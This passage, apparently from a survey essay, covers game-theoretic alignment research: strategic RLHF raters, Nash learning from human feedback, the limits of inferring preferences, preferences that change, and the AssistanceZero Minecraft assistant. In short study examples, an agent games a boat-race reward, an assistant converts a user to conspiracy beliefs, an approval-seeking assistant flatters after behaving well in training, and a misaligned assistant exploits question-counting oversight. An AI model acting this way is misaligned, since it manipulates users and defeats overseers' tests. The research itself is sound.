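An RLHF rater loses nothing by misreporting her preferences, and her click may affect a model that millions of people use. When developers pool comparisons from many raters, the fitted scores in effect follow the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by how often it beats the others. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, B wins by 7 points to A's 6. If one of the first three raters falsely claims to prefer C to B, A and B tie, and if two of them do, A wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that developers should treat data collection as a problem of designing incentives.

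Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one rater can greatly reduce the group's welfare by misreporting her preferences. They model each rater's reward as a weighted sum of known features of an answer, such as length and formality. In their example, one rater disagrees strongly with all the others. She claims a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. A method that maximises estimated total welfare then picks a policy worth almost nothing to the group.

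Their own method uses medians. If three people put weights of 1, 2 and 4 on formality, the median is 2, and the third person can't raise it by claiming 100. The method estimates every rater's weights with a margin of error, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best if the errors turn out as badly as possible. The main assumption is that the developer can adjust each feature independently. Under that assumption, a rater's gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater.

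Accuracy takes far more data. The bound on the welfare lost has two parts, which grow with √(d/k) and k√(d/n), where d is the number of features, k the number of raters and n the number of comparisons per rater. With ten features, a hundred raters and all other factors set to 1, the second part falls to 0.1 only after ten million comparisons per rater. The first part also relies on the median weight being close to the average, which fails if a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. If three people give formality weights of +1, +1 and −5, the median is +1, which means choosing more formality, although less would produce higher total welfare.

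Other proposals reward raters for honesty. Some adapt VCG payments to RLHF, an approach that Kleine Buening and colleagues consider often impractical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points to peer prediction, in which payments depend on how a person's answers relate to those of others. Peer prediction suits careless raters better than determined ones, who may give up a small payment to influence the model. Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan propose giving more weight over time to the raters who prove most accurate. That makes sense when raters are judging facts, but less so when they want different things.

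### Games between policies

Several other game models concern human preferences but don't include people as players. One of them is Nash learning from human feedback. The survey by Cai and colleagues groups it with strategic reporting under "preference diversity", although the two have different players and answer different questions.

| Model | Players | What people do | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
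| Multi-principal assistance game | several people and an assistant | choose demonstrations for their own benefit | Do people gain by misleading the assistant? |
| Strategic reporting | raters, under the developer's rule | choose what to report | Do raters gain by lying? |
| Nash learning from human feedback | two policies | supply comparisons, assumed honest | Can a rival policy win more often? |
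| Stackelberg search for errors | two language models | label the comparisons that the search finds | Where is the preference model unreliable? |

In Zhang and colleagues' work on incentives, the self-interested players are AI agents, and people write the rules. In their example, two agents divide a cake, and a rule that the cutter chooses second leads even greedy agents to divide it equally.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model of RLHF with a preference model, which takes two answers to a prompt and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Two policies then compete, and each one's payoff is how often its answers win. The aim is the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

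π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Two players who both use this policy are in equilibrium, and the method is named after the full term, Nash equilibrium.

The approach matters most for preferences that run in a circle, like those in the earlier example of answers A, B and C. Majorities can form such a circle even if every individual is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers as follows:

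- Group 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Group 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Group 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, each time by 2 to 1. If raters compare all pairs equally often, each answer wins half of its comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. Without the drift penalty, the equilibrium again gives each answer a third of the time. For any other mixture, some rival policy wins more than half of comparisons. For example, if a policy gives A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each, a rival that always gives C wins 51.7% of comparisons.

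Small changes in the population make the two methods diverge. If group 1 shrinks to 32% and the other two grow to 34% each, C wins 51% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and A wins 49%. C now has the highest score, so a policy that maximises the score always gives C, although 66% of people prefer B to C. The equilibrium hardly changes, giving A and C 32% of the time each and B 36%.

Scores also depend on which comparisons the raters made. If they compared only A with B and B with C in the original cycle, the scores would imply that A beats C 80% of the time, when it actually loses to C two times in three. A preference model doesn't have this built-in error, but with limited data it can still be wrong about a pair that nobody compared.

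Munos and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium when it includes the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, and they give an algorithm that approaches this equilibrium. Each step blends the current policy with the reference model and raises the probability of answers that tend to beat the blend. After T steps, the distance from the equilibrium, measured by KL divergence, is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps. The proof covers policies stored as tables of probabilities, not neural networks.

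Munos and colleagues also trained neural networks to summarise text. Another language model judged the summaries and preferred their best version to an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. They do not claim that this shows their method is better, because the two systems learned from different models of preference. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to image generators. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies it without retraining the model, by sampling several answers to one prompt, comparing them in pairs and computing an approximate equilibrium among them.

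### What an unbeaten policy leaves out

Without the drift penalty, the equilibrium guarantees that no other policy wins more than half of its comparisons with the equilibrium policy, averaged over people. The penalty weakens this guarantee because it pulls the policy towards what the reference model already tends to write. Even the full guarantee is only a form of majority rule. If A and B are the only possible answers and 51% of people prefer A, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives A, and the other 49% never get the answer they prefer.

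Munos and colleagues argue that in an example like the three-group cycle, an equal mixture of answers fits the diversity of human preferences better than a single answer. But the policy mixes answers there only because the majority preferences form a cycle, and it does not generally give minorities a share.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose 51 people each gain 1 more from A than from B, and 49 people each gain 10 more from B than from A. The equilibrium gives A, for a total gain of 51, when B would have produced 490. It would still give A if there were also a compromise that everyone ranked second.

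Even with this guarantee, raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose each group in the cycle is a single person, and the first person values A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0. If she reports honestly, the equilibrium is the equal mixture, which is worth 6.3 to her on average. If she falsely ranks B above A, B beats both other answers by 2 to 1, so the equilibrium always gives B, which is worth 9 to her. The policy is then unbeaten according to the reported preferences, but two of the three people actually prefer A to B.

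### Searching for a preference model's mistakes

Even with honest raters, a policy trained against a preference model can learn to exploit that model's errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses a Stackelberg game to look for these errors so that people can label the affected comparisons. Both players are language models. The leader answers a prompt, and the follower reads that answer and writes an alternative. Five preference models then judge the pair. The follower tries to maximize their disagreement, and the leader tries to keep it low.

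The game provably has exactly one equilibrium if the sets of prompts and answers are finite and penalties keep both players near their reference models. At this equilibrium, the follower's probability of choosing an alternative rises exponentially with the disagreement it causes, much as a noisily rational person's probability of choosing an option rises with its value. The algorithm converges to this equilibrium if the follower adapts faster than the leader. As with Nash learning, the proof covers policies represented as tables of probabilities.

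How useful the search is depends on whether disagreement is a sign of error. In tests by Formenti and colleagues, another language model, rather than people, supplied the "true" preferences. The five models' average judgement was right on 92% of the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement and 59% of the tenth with the most. The researchers then flagged comparisons with more disagreement than 90% of the untrained players' comparisons. Training the players raised the share of comparisons that were both flagged and wrong from 4.4% to 9.6%.

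But the untrained players produced more errors overall, 34.3% against 19.4%. Only 29.7% of the trained players' flagged comparisons were errors, so people with a limited number of labels would have found more errors by labelling the untrained players' comparisons at random than by labelling the flagged ones. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage applies only to errors above a disagreement threshold, and they haven't yet tested whether correcting these errors makes a preference model more reliable. The search can also miss errors that all five models share. For example, if the raters who produced the training data all liked flattery, the models could agree with one another and still be wrong.

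## Theory: what behaviour cannot reveal and fixed payoffs cannot represent

Every model so far assumes a connection between what a person wants and what she does. She may give a best response, choose better options more often than worse ones, or exaggerate in a predictable direction. The modeller supplies this assumption, and the assistant uses it to infer θ from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without any such assumption, the assistant could learn nothing about her preferences, however long it watched her.

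### Two explanations for the same clicks

Suppose a writing program has two buttons, "correct" and "rewrite", and a person presses "rewrite" for nine drafts in ten. Two explanations fit:

- She wants rewrites and presses the wrong button one time in ten.
- She wants corrections and presses the wrong button nine times in ten, perhaps because "rewrite" sounds more professional.

Both explanations give "rewrite" a probability of 0.9 for every draft, so her clicks never change the odds between them. An assistant that starts 80% sure that she wants rewrites will still be 80% sure after a million drafts. If the right edit is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0, the formula for a noisily rational person fits the first explanation when β is about 2.2 and the second when β is about −2.2. Researchers normally require β to be positive, but her clicks don't justify this requirement.

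Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her skills, habits and errors. The assistant sees only her behaviour, p(R). They assume it knows this behaviour perfectly, including what she would do in situations that haven't come up, so more data cannot help. For any reward function, some planner fits what she does, such as one that ignores the reward function and always produces her actual behaviour.

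The assistant can't guarantee a low loss by randomising either. Suppose it rewrites with probability q and corrects otherwise. Its average loss is 1 − q if she wants rewrites and q if she wants corrections, and one of these is at least 1/2. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to extend this to larger problems. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

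### Why simple explanations do not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. By this measure, three useless explanations are always among the simplest:

- She wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and she always succeeds.
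- At every moment she wants to avoid exactly what she is doing, and she always fails.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because every explanation has to generate the same behaviour. A sensible explanation would also have to specify her biases, which takes a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the buyers would have to include that difference.

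Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so their results cover only languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. A more worrying result holds whether or not sensible explanations are longer. If we reverse all her preferences in the sensible explanation and add a step to the planner that reverses them again before she acts, her behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. So an assistant can't use simplicity to tell whether she wants good prose or bad prose, even if it has somehow ruled out the useless explanations.

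### Assumptions that make inference possible

People infer each other's wants every day, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they include views about what counts as a mistake.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a candidate from psychology called resource rationality, the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. It predicts which errors people will make and gives more weight to choices they have thought about. Suppose the person presses "rewrite" for nine drafts in ten when she is in a hurry but for only three in ten when she takes a minute to think. The assistant would then conclude that she probably wants corrections. The reversed explanation,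 in which extra time makes her better at defeating her own wishes, still fits her choices, but that would not be a sensible use of time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this may solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version in which biases were efficient in the environment where people evolved. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. Even if resource rationality works, it doesn't refute their theorem, because it is the kind of assumption they say an assistant needs.

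An assistant can also combine several kinds of feedback. Suppose she usually presses "rewrite", but she also tells the assistant to keep her wording and undoes most of its rewrites. Let the assistant assume that each kind of behaviour points to what she wants with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and start from even odds. The probability that she wants corrections is then

0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.8

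If the assistant assumed a reliability of 0.5, the answer would stay at 0.5. More kinds of feedback therefore help only if the assistant may assume that most of them are more often right than wrong, and that they don't all share the same error. Her own account of her values can't replace this assumption, because people's answers to such questions change with the order of the questions. Text may be a better source for the assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models learn roughly how people use words such as "helpful" and "honest", which choices alone might never reveal.

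Sometimes the ambiguity doesn't affect what the assistant should do. Both a correction and a rewrite would fix a misspelled name, so the assistant can fix it without knowing which she wants. Doubling every reward, or adding 3 to each, also leaves the best action unchanged. But scale matters when the assistant compares her reward with something else. A β of 2.2 with a difference of 1 between the two edits predicts the same clicks as a β of 4.4 with a difference of 0.5. If a rewrite costs her 0.7 more than a correction, it is worth buying only in the first case. The same problem arises when an assistant adds up several people's rewards.

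### Preferences that change

An assistance game fixes θ at the start, and even Shirali's user with two selves keeps the same preferences throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let θ change from step to step. The next θ depends on the present state, the present θ and what the assistant does:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here θ stands for anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including her beliefs and moods. The assistant can now raise its reward either by satisfying her present preferences or by changing them to ones that are easier to satisfy.

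In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. At first he rates being shown them at −100 and doesn't want the assistant to show him any, even if he becomes a believer. Once he is a believer, he rates being shown them at +100 and always wants more. The assistant needs some standard for deciding which of these preferences count.

Suppose the assistant scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Showing him the theories yields −100 once and +100 at every later step. If the assistant plans more than two steps ahead, its best plan is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the average reward is higher after the change than it could be without the change, an assistant with a long enough horizon will bring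 the change about.

Judging the whole course of events by Bob's final preferences makes converting him even more attractive. Conversion is worthwhile after a single step, because Bob, now a believer, approves of what the assistant did.

Following Bob's initial preferences seems safer, since the assistant gains nothing by changing the standard it has to meet. But if Bob is already a believer when they meet, the assistant will keep him one, and it will convert him back if he changes his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. He will become one only if his assistant encourages him, and he will then dislike the life, rating it at −10 per step. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will make him a poet and keep him one indefinitely.

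Carroll and colleagues compare these standards with existing training methods. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time use something close to current preferences. RLHF for language models resembles using final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer can score well by persuading or flattering them. A developer who learned a reward model once and then trained an assistant against it over long conversations would be using initial preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticises preference training for fixing its target when raters give their judgements and not updating it as users and the world change.

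Carroll and colleagues examine five other standards and find a difficulty with each.

| Standard | How it judges the assistant | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Natural preferences | by the preferences the person would have had without the assistant | Derek still becomes a poet, and nobody's preferences can improve with the assistant's help |
| No influence | by current preferences, but the assistant must leave their development unchanged | in most of the examples, the best it can do is nothing |
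| One step at a time | by the immediate reward only | clickbait still pays, and the assistant can't plan |
| One privileged reward function | by the preferences the designer considers correct | somebody has to choose them, and pursuing them can still change the person |
| Unanimity | every preference the person could come to have must rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing | often only doing nothing qualifies |

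A better formula may not exist. Many people would approve of an assistant that persisted with music lessons that bored Bob at first and delighted him later, although every number in the model could be the same as in the case of the conspiracy theories. A standard based only on these numbers has to treat both cases alike.

This problem arises even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant knows all the possible reward functions and how they change, so better inference would not solve it. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when a person's preferences change.

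Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose regulating an assistant's influence on preferences directly. They treat a person's preferences as a changing state with several layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The assistant tries to increase her estimated well-being under five constraints:

- It must not increase conflict between the layers beyond a set limit.
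- By the end, she must not regret the course of events too much.
- Her preferences may differ only so much from what they would have been under a baseline policy, and may shift only so fast.
- It must not make her factual beliefs less accurate on average.
- The less certain it is of what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

The model also separates the assistant's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how a program frames a choice, because designers and institutions control that design.

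The constraint on regret uses the person's final preferences, so Bob's conversion would satisfy it. The limit on influence therefore has to prevent his conversion, and whether it does depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some settings and a human tutor for education. They concede that non-intervention is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, who may need the assistant to intervene. Their formula also compares average preference states. If an assistant were equally likely to push a person towards either of two opposite extremes, her average state would not change, and the formula would give an influence of zero. Kanwal and Tran leave the measures and limits open, so their proposal doesn't settle which changes are acceptable, though it requires designers to say which they accept.

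### Payoffs that nobody can write in full

So far the difficulty has been learning which reward function a person has, or which of several should count. The person's reward function also has to cover situations that the assistant's designers didn't think of. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this to writing a contract. A complete contract would state what an employee earns for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts leave gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting more terms costs too much, courts can't verify some facts, or both sides expect to renegotiate when they know more.

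Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets that gave points without finishing the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models, for which a complete reward would have to cover every possible answer to every prompt. A thousand common words can form up to 10³⁰ ten-word answers.

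In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when a contract can reward only part of a job, it can be better to weaken the reward for the part that is easy to measure. For instance, a teacher paid by test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, a writing assistant rewarded for every correction might start to "correct" sentences that had nothing wrong with them. A larger reward would make this worse if nobody was measuring whether its edits preserved the author's voice.

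People also rely on rules outside the contract. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because law and custom add an implied term against breaking things. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes would knock it over. Adding a rule against breaking vases wouldn't be enough, because breaking the vase may be right if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a robot needs some way to consult a community's norms, much as the worker does, because nobody can build them all in.

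Assistance games only partly avoid this problem. The designer must still specify Θ, the set of possible reward functions, though not which one is right. If no θ in Θ gives any weight to vases, Bayes' rule will keep the probability that she cares about them at zero, whatever she does.

### Options a person cannot rank

A reward function also gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security without political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better without finding them equally good. If she did find them equally good, a €100 bonus for moving would make her prefer to move, but many people in her position would still be undecided.

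No utility function u can represent this. If neither moving nor moving with the bonus is better or worse than staying, all three must have the same number:

u(stay) = u(move) = u(move with €100)

But she would rather move with the bonus than without it, so the last number must also be higher than the second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences of this kind.

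RLHF raters usually have to pick one answer even when they can't rank the two. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will look boundedly rational to the assistant, because she may choose one option today and the other tomorrow. The assistant may then treat her hesitation as error. In the off-switch game, the more error the assistant expects from her, the less reason it has to defer to her, although people would often want to make these difficult choices themselves.

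One alternative is to give each option several scores. Suppose staying scores 5 for freedom and 2 for security, and moving scores 2 for freedom and 5 for security. With the bonus, moving scores 5.1 for security. If the assistant ranks one option above another only when it is at least as good on both scores and better on one, it will prefer moving with the bonus to moving without it, but will still let her choose between staying and moving.

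However, this rule gives less guidance as the number of values grows. If the scores are random and independent, the rule ranks half of all pairs when there are two values, but only one pair in 512 when there are ten. An assistant that asked about every pair the rule left unranked would be of little use.

### Norms and roles in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target even where people have clear ones. A preference ranks one option above another but does not include the reasons. Suppose two authors prefer a revised paragraph, one because it is clearer and the other because it is shorter. They make the same choice but want different things from the next revision, so an assistant that learned only their choices would sometimes serve one of them badly. People often construct preferences from their reasons when they have to choose, which helps explain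 why the same person chooses differently in different contexts.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question what RLHF measures. A rater who picks the answer that follows the instructions better is judging its quality as an answer of that kind, not reporting what she wants, let alone what the eventual user wants. On their reading, RLHF already teaches a model a standard for one kind of task, and developers make a mistake when they treat the result as a person's general preferences.

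"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. An AI writing assistant might follow the standards of a good editor, who corrects errors, keeps the author's meaning and marks every change. This editor wouldn't try to change the author's taste to make her easier to please, and wouldn't need to decide which of her future selves should judge the work.

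But norms bring back some of the earlier problems. An assistant that learns norms from behaviour has to tell a norm from a common lapse, which requires assumptions like those Armstrong and Mindermann describe. People who negotiate a standard may also exaggerate their demands, as Ana and Ben did over the length of their report.

Defenders of preference models have a good answer, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly accept. In narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people readily trade price against quality and time against comfort, so one number per option works well enough. For broader tasks, a utility function can rank whole histories instead of single outcomes, so it can give weight to keeping a promise or to how an editor treats an author. A designer can also aim for what a person would want if she knew the facts and had thought about them, which would address the case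 of someone who presses "rewrite" only because it sounds professional.

Norms also need some justification, and an obvious one is that the people who live under them would, on reflection, prefer them to the alternatives. Most people would think a standard needed changing if it regularly produced results that nobody affected by it wanted. On this view, preferences are still basic, and roles are a practical way of serving them. A list of norms also gives no way to weigh one against another, whereas with a payoff we can calculate when asking is worthwhile, as in the off-switch game.

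This answer is convincing for narrow tasks, but less so as the utility function becomes more general. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples more. But a utility function over whole histories that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else would explain her behaviour just as well. So the flexibility that lets preferences include norms also makes them harder to identify. Informed preferences don't settle Derek's case either, because his later dislike of being a poet need not be better informed than his earlier ambition. An assistant that helps someone for years needs a view about which changes in her are legitimate, and her preferences at any one time may not provide one.

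### From a stipulated payoff to a trained system

Even if a designer could solve all these problems and write down exactly the right payoff, the assistant would still have to pursue it. In economics, a drastic remedy for incomplete contracts is to sell the firm to the agent, who then keeps all the profits and has every reason to run it well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to giving a robot the true human utility function, which an assistance game does by definition.

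A developer can't stipulate this for a trained system. Training adjusts the system in response to its outputs and selects whatever produces the rewarded behaviour. For example, one writing assistant might aim at what is good for the author and another at her approval. Each can make a sound edit, which benefits the author, or a flattering one, which doesn't. The table shows how often people approve of each edit.

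| | Sound edit | Flattering edit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert raters, during training | 90% | 30% |
| Authors, in use | 70% | 80% |

During training, both assistants make the sound edit every time, so rewards for approved edits can't favour one over the other. After training, the assistant that aims at approval switches to flattery. The theorems about assistance games apply only to the other assistant. A third system might behave the same way during training but have no aims, only repeating what earned rewards.

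This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, with the developer trying to infer the assistant's aims. She has some advantages, because she can run the assistant as often as she likes and examine its internal workings. She wouldn't need to know its aims if she knew what it would do in every situation, but she can't test them all, so she has to assume something about how its behaviour will carry over to new ones. Its internal workings may provide better evidence, but she still has to decide which internal patterns count as aims.

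Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognise part of this gap. They write that a designer and an AI system share a goal in principle, but that the system's actual goal comes from the reward function it was given. Any difference between these goals puts the system and the person in a game with conflicting interests, even if the system is too simple to resist correction. They suggest that an assistant's willingness to ask for human input might serve as a costly signal, since a misaligned assistant loses more than an aligned one when it is overruled. However, they note that if people simply count its questions, a misaligned assistant could exploit this by asking only when little is at stake. Their account still assumes that the system pursues the reward function it was given, but training can leave open which goal a system pursues, as the approval-seeking assistant shows.

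None of the theorems discussed so far shows that training produces a system with the payoff and beliefs that the games describe. Developers can use the theorems to decide what to test, for example whether a system waits more often when it is less sure that an action is good. But an assistant that seeks approval would also wait whenever the people grading the test approved of waiting, so passing would not show that a system has the payoff and beliefs of the AI player in the off-switch game.

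## Simulations and experiments with people

Most theorems about assistance games concern players who compute what is best for them. Researchers have tested these games mainly on simulated people, whose behaviour they can specify, and only occasionally on real people.

### Simulated people

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their claim about teaching on a simulated navigation task. A person steers a robot across a grid for the first half of the time, and then the robot starts from a random cell and steers itself. The grid contains 3 or 10 landmarks, whose positions both players know. Each landmark raises or lowers the reward of the cells around it by a weight between −1 and 1. Only the person knows these weights, which make up θ.

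An expert demonstrator heads for the best cell and stays there. The robot learns where that cell is but little about the rest of the grid, which is a drawback if it later starts next to a different good cell. An instructive demonstrator instead looks for the path that maximises

(reward along the path) − η · (mismatch)²

The mismatch is the difference between the time the path spends near each landmark and the time the robot would expect from a noisily rational person with her θ. The constant η sets how much reward she will give up for a better match. Suppose two landmarks yield rewards of 1 and 0.9 per step, she has ten steps, and the robot would expect her to spend 5.5 steps at the first and 4.5 at the second. Staying at the first yields 10 with a squared mismatch of 40.5, while an even split yields 9.5 with a squared mismatch of 0.5. With η = 0.1, staying scores 5.95 and the even split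 scores 9.45, so she visits both.

Each demonstrator taught the robot 500 randomly drawn reward functions. After instructive demonstrations, the robot lost less reward through errors in its estimate of θ, and the estimate was closer to the truth on the other two measures. Both results held with 3 landmarks and with 10, though the advantage on those two measures was larger with 3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied how rational the robot assumed the person to be. The robot lost the least reward when it assumed that her choices were moderately noisy. If it assumes that she moves at random, it learns nothing from her path. If it assumes that she is perfectly rational, it expects the same path from everyone with the same favourite cell, so she can't use her path to inform it about the other cells.

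Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their theory on the block game by computing what a literal and a pragmatic assistant would believe for a range of priors and noise levels. Their formulas show that the pragmatic assistant depends heavily on the person being careful. Suppose she wants the wide shape and puts her block at the side, and the literal assistant in her reasoning has a β of 1. The pragmatic assistant then favours the wide shape only if her own β exceeds about 2.7 when the prior probability of that shape is 0.2, or about 270 when it is 0.01. Her move signals the wide shape only if people who want the tall shape build upwards first, and at a prior of 0.01 they gain just 0.017 points by doing so.

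In both tests the simulated person follows the theory, and the assistant's model of her is right or nearly right. Such tests can show that an algorithm runs, how large an effect is, and how much noise makes it disappear, but not that people teach this way. Statistical significance adds little when researchers can simulate as many people as they like. In Milli and Dragan's data from real participants, the pragmatic assistant had no measurable advantage even with people who were trying to teach.

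### A building assistant for Minecraft

For years, researchers solved assistance games only for tasks with fewer than twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant trained for a task with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which a person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft. She sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what she does with them.

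The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The players can move, place blocks and break them, which makes over 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any given moment. Both players gain 1 when either brings the grid a step closer to the blueprint and lose 1 when either takes it a step further away. The blueprints are houses that people had designed for an earlier dataset, and the assistant faced different houses in testing than in training. Houses have a lot in common, so a few blocks can reveal much of the plan. Digging a foundation requires hardly any knowledge of the plan, but adding decorations requires a lot.

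Laidlaw and colleagues make the problem manageable by building a fixed model of how people act and then looking for the assistant's best response to it. Like Fern and colleagues before them, they treat the person as part of the environment. The simulated person doesn't choose her strategy in response to the assistant's, so the result need not be an equilibrium.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts the assistant's behaviour directly in response to reward. It failed because most of the assistant's blocks are wrong early in training and lose reward, so the assistant learns to build almost nothing. Even with the best of many variants, it built only 7% of the house. That variant rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may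 gain reward by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search has to know what each move leads to and what it is worth. In an assistance game, both depend on θ and on what the person does next. AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs:

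- how promising each of the assistant's actions looks
- how much reward will follow from the present position
- the probability of each type of block in each cell of the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next

The search tries an action, samples a likely reply from the person, estimates the reward by averaging over possible houses, and continues from there. Suppose the assistant thinks that a brick belongs in an empty cell with probability 0.7. Placing the brick now is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the person's next move will reveal whether the brick belongs there, waiting is worth 0.7, ignoring the delay, because the assistant will then place the brick only if it does. The same reasoning applies in the off-switch game, but here the assistant learns by watching the person build.

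Training alternates between playing and learning. The network learns to imitate the actions the search chose and to predict the rewards, houses and human actions it encountered. Another term in the training objective discourages forgetting earlier predictions, because otherwise the network's predictions tend to favor the houses it has seen most recently. In one comparison, removing that term cut the assistant's share of the house from 25% to 18%, and removing the network's memory of past moves cut it to zero.

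When Laidlaw and colleagues paired the assistant with a simulated person who imitated human players, the pair completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the simulated person alone. The assistant built 27% of the house, and the simulated person's placing and breaking actions fell from 200 to 158. The trained network did equally well without search during play, so AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO does not come from extra computation at that stage.

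### Which model of the person works

An assistant that plans using a model of a person needs that model to be accurate. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, using 18 recordings of five people building houses. In half of the recordings, an experienced player served as the assistant. The table shows four of the models. Prediction error is the cross entropy, averaged over what people did when building alone. Lower is better, because it means the model gave higher probability to what they did.

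| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real participants | – | 80% |

The noisily rational model, on which much of the theory relies, predicted people worst and built far faster than they did. A likely reason is that people can build a house in many equally efficient orders. Rationality determines the finished house but barely constrains which block the person places next, and the assistant has to learn from the order. Assistants trained with the two reward-based models also did worst when paired with the other simulated people.

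Pure imitation predicts single actions well, but its small errors accumulate until the simulated person does worse than real people. The best compromise uses the imitation model to guide a search for rewarding actions, so that the simulated person behaves like a human but still finishes the house. Laidlaw and colleagues used this method for their remaining experiments. They also found that an imitation model predicts people better when it uses earlier moves as well as the current state, although their formal definition makes the person's behaviour depend only on the state and θ.

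### The study with live participants

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained much as language models usually are. The "pretraining" assistant used a network that learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the person's actions without seeing the blueprint. Like an autocomplete tool, the assistant acted when it was confident of what the person would do next. The "fine-tuned" assistant started from the same network and learned to imitate the experienced human assistant. The table shows how each did with the best simulated person.

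| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

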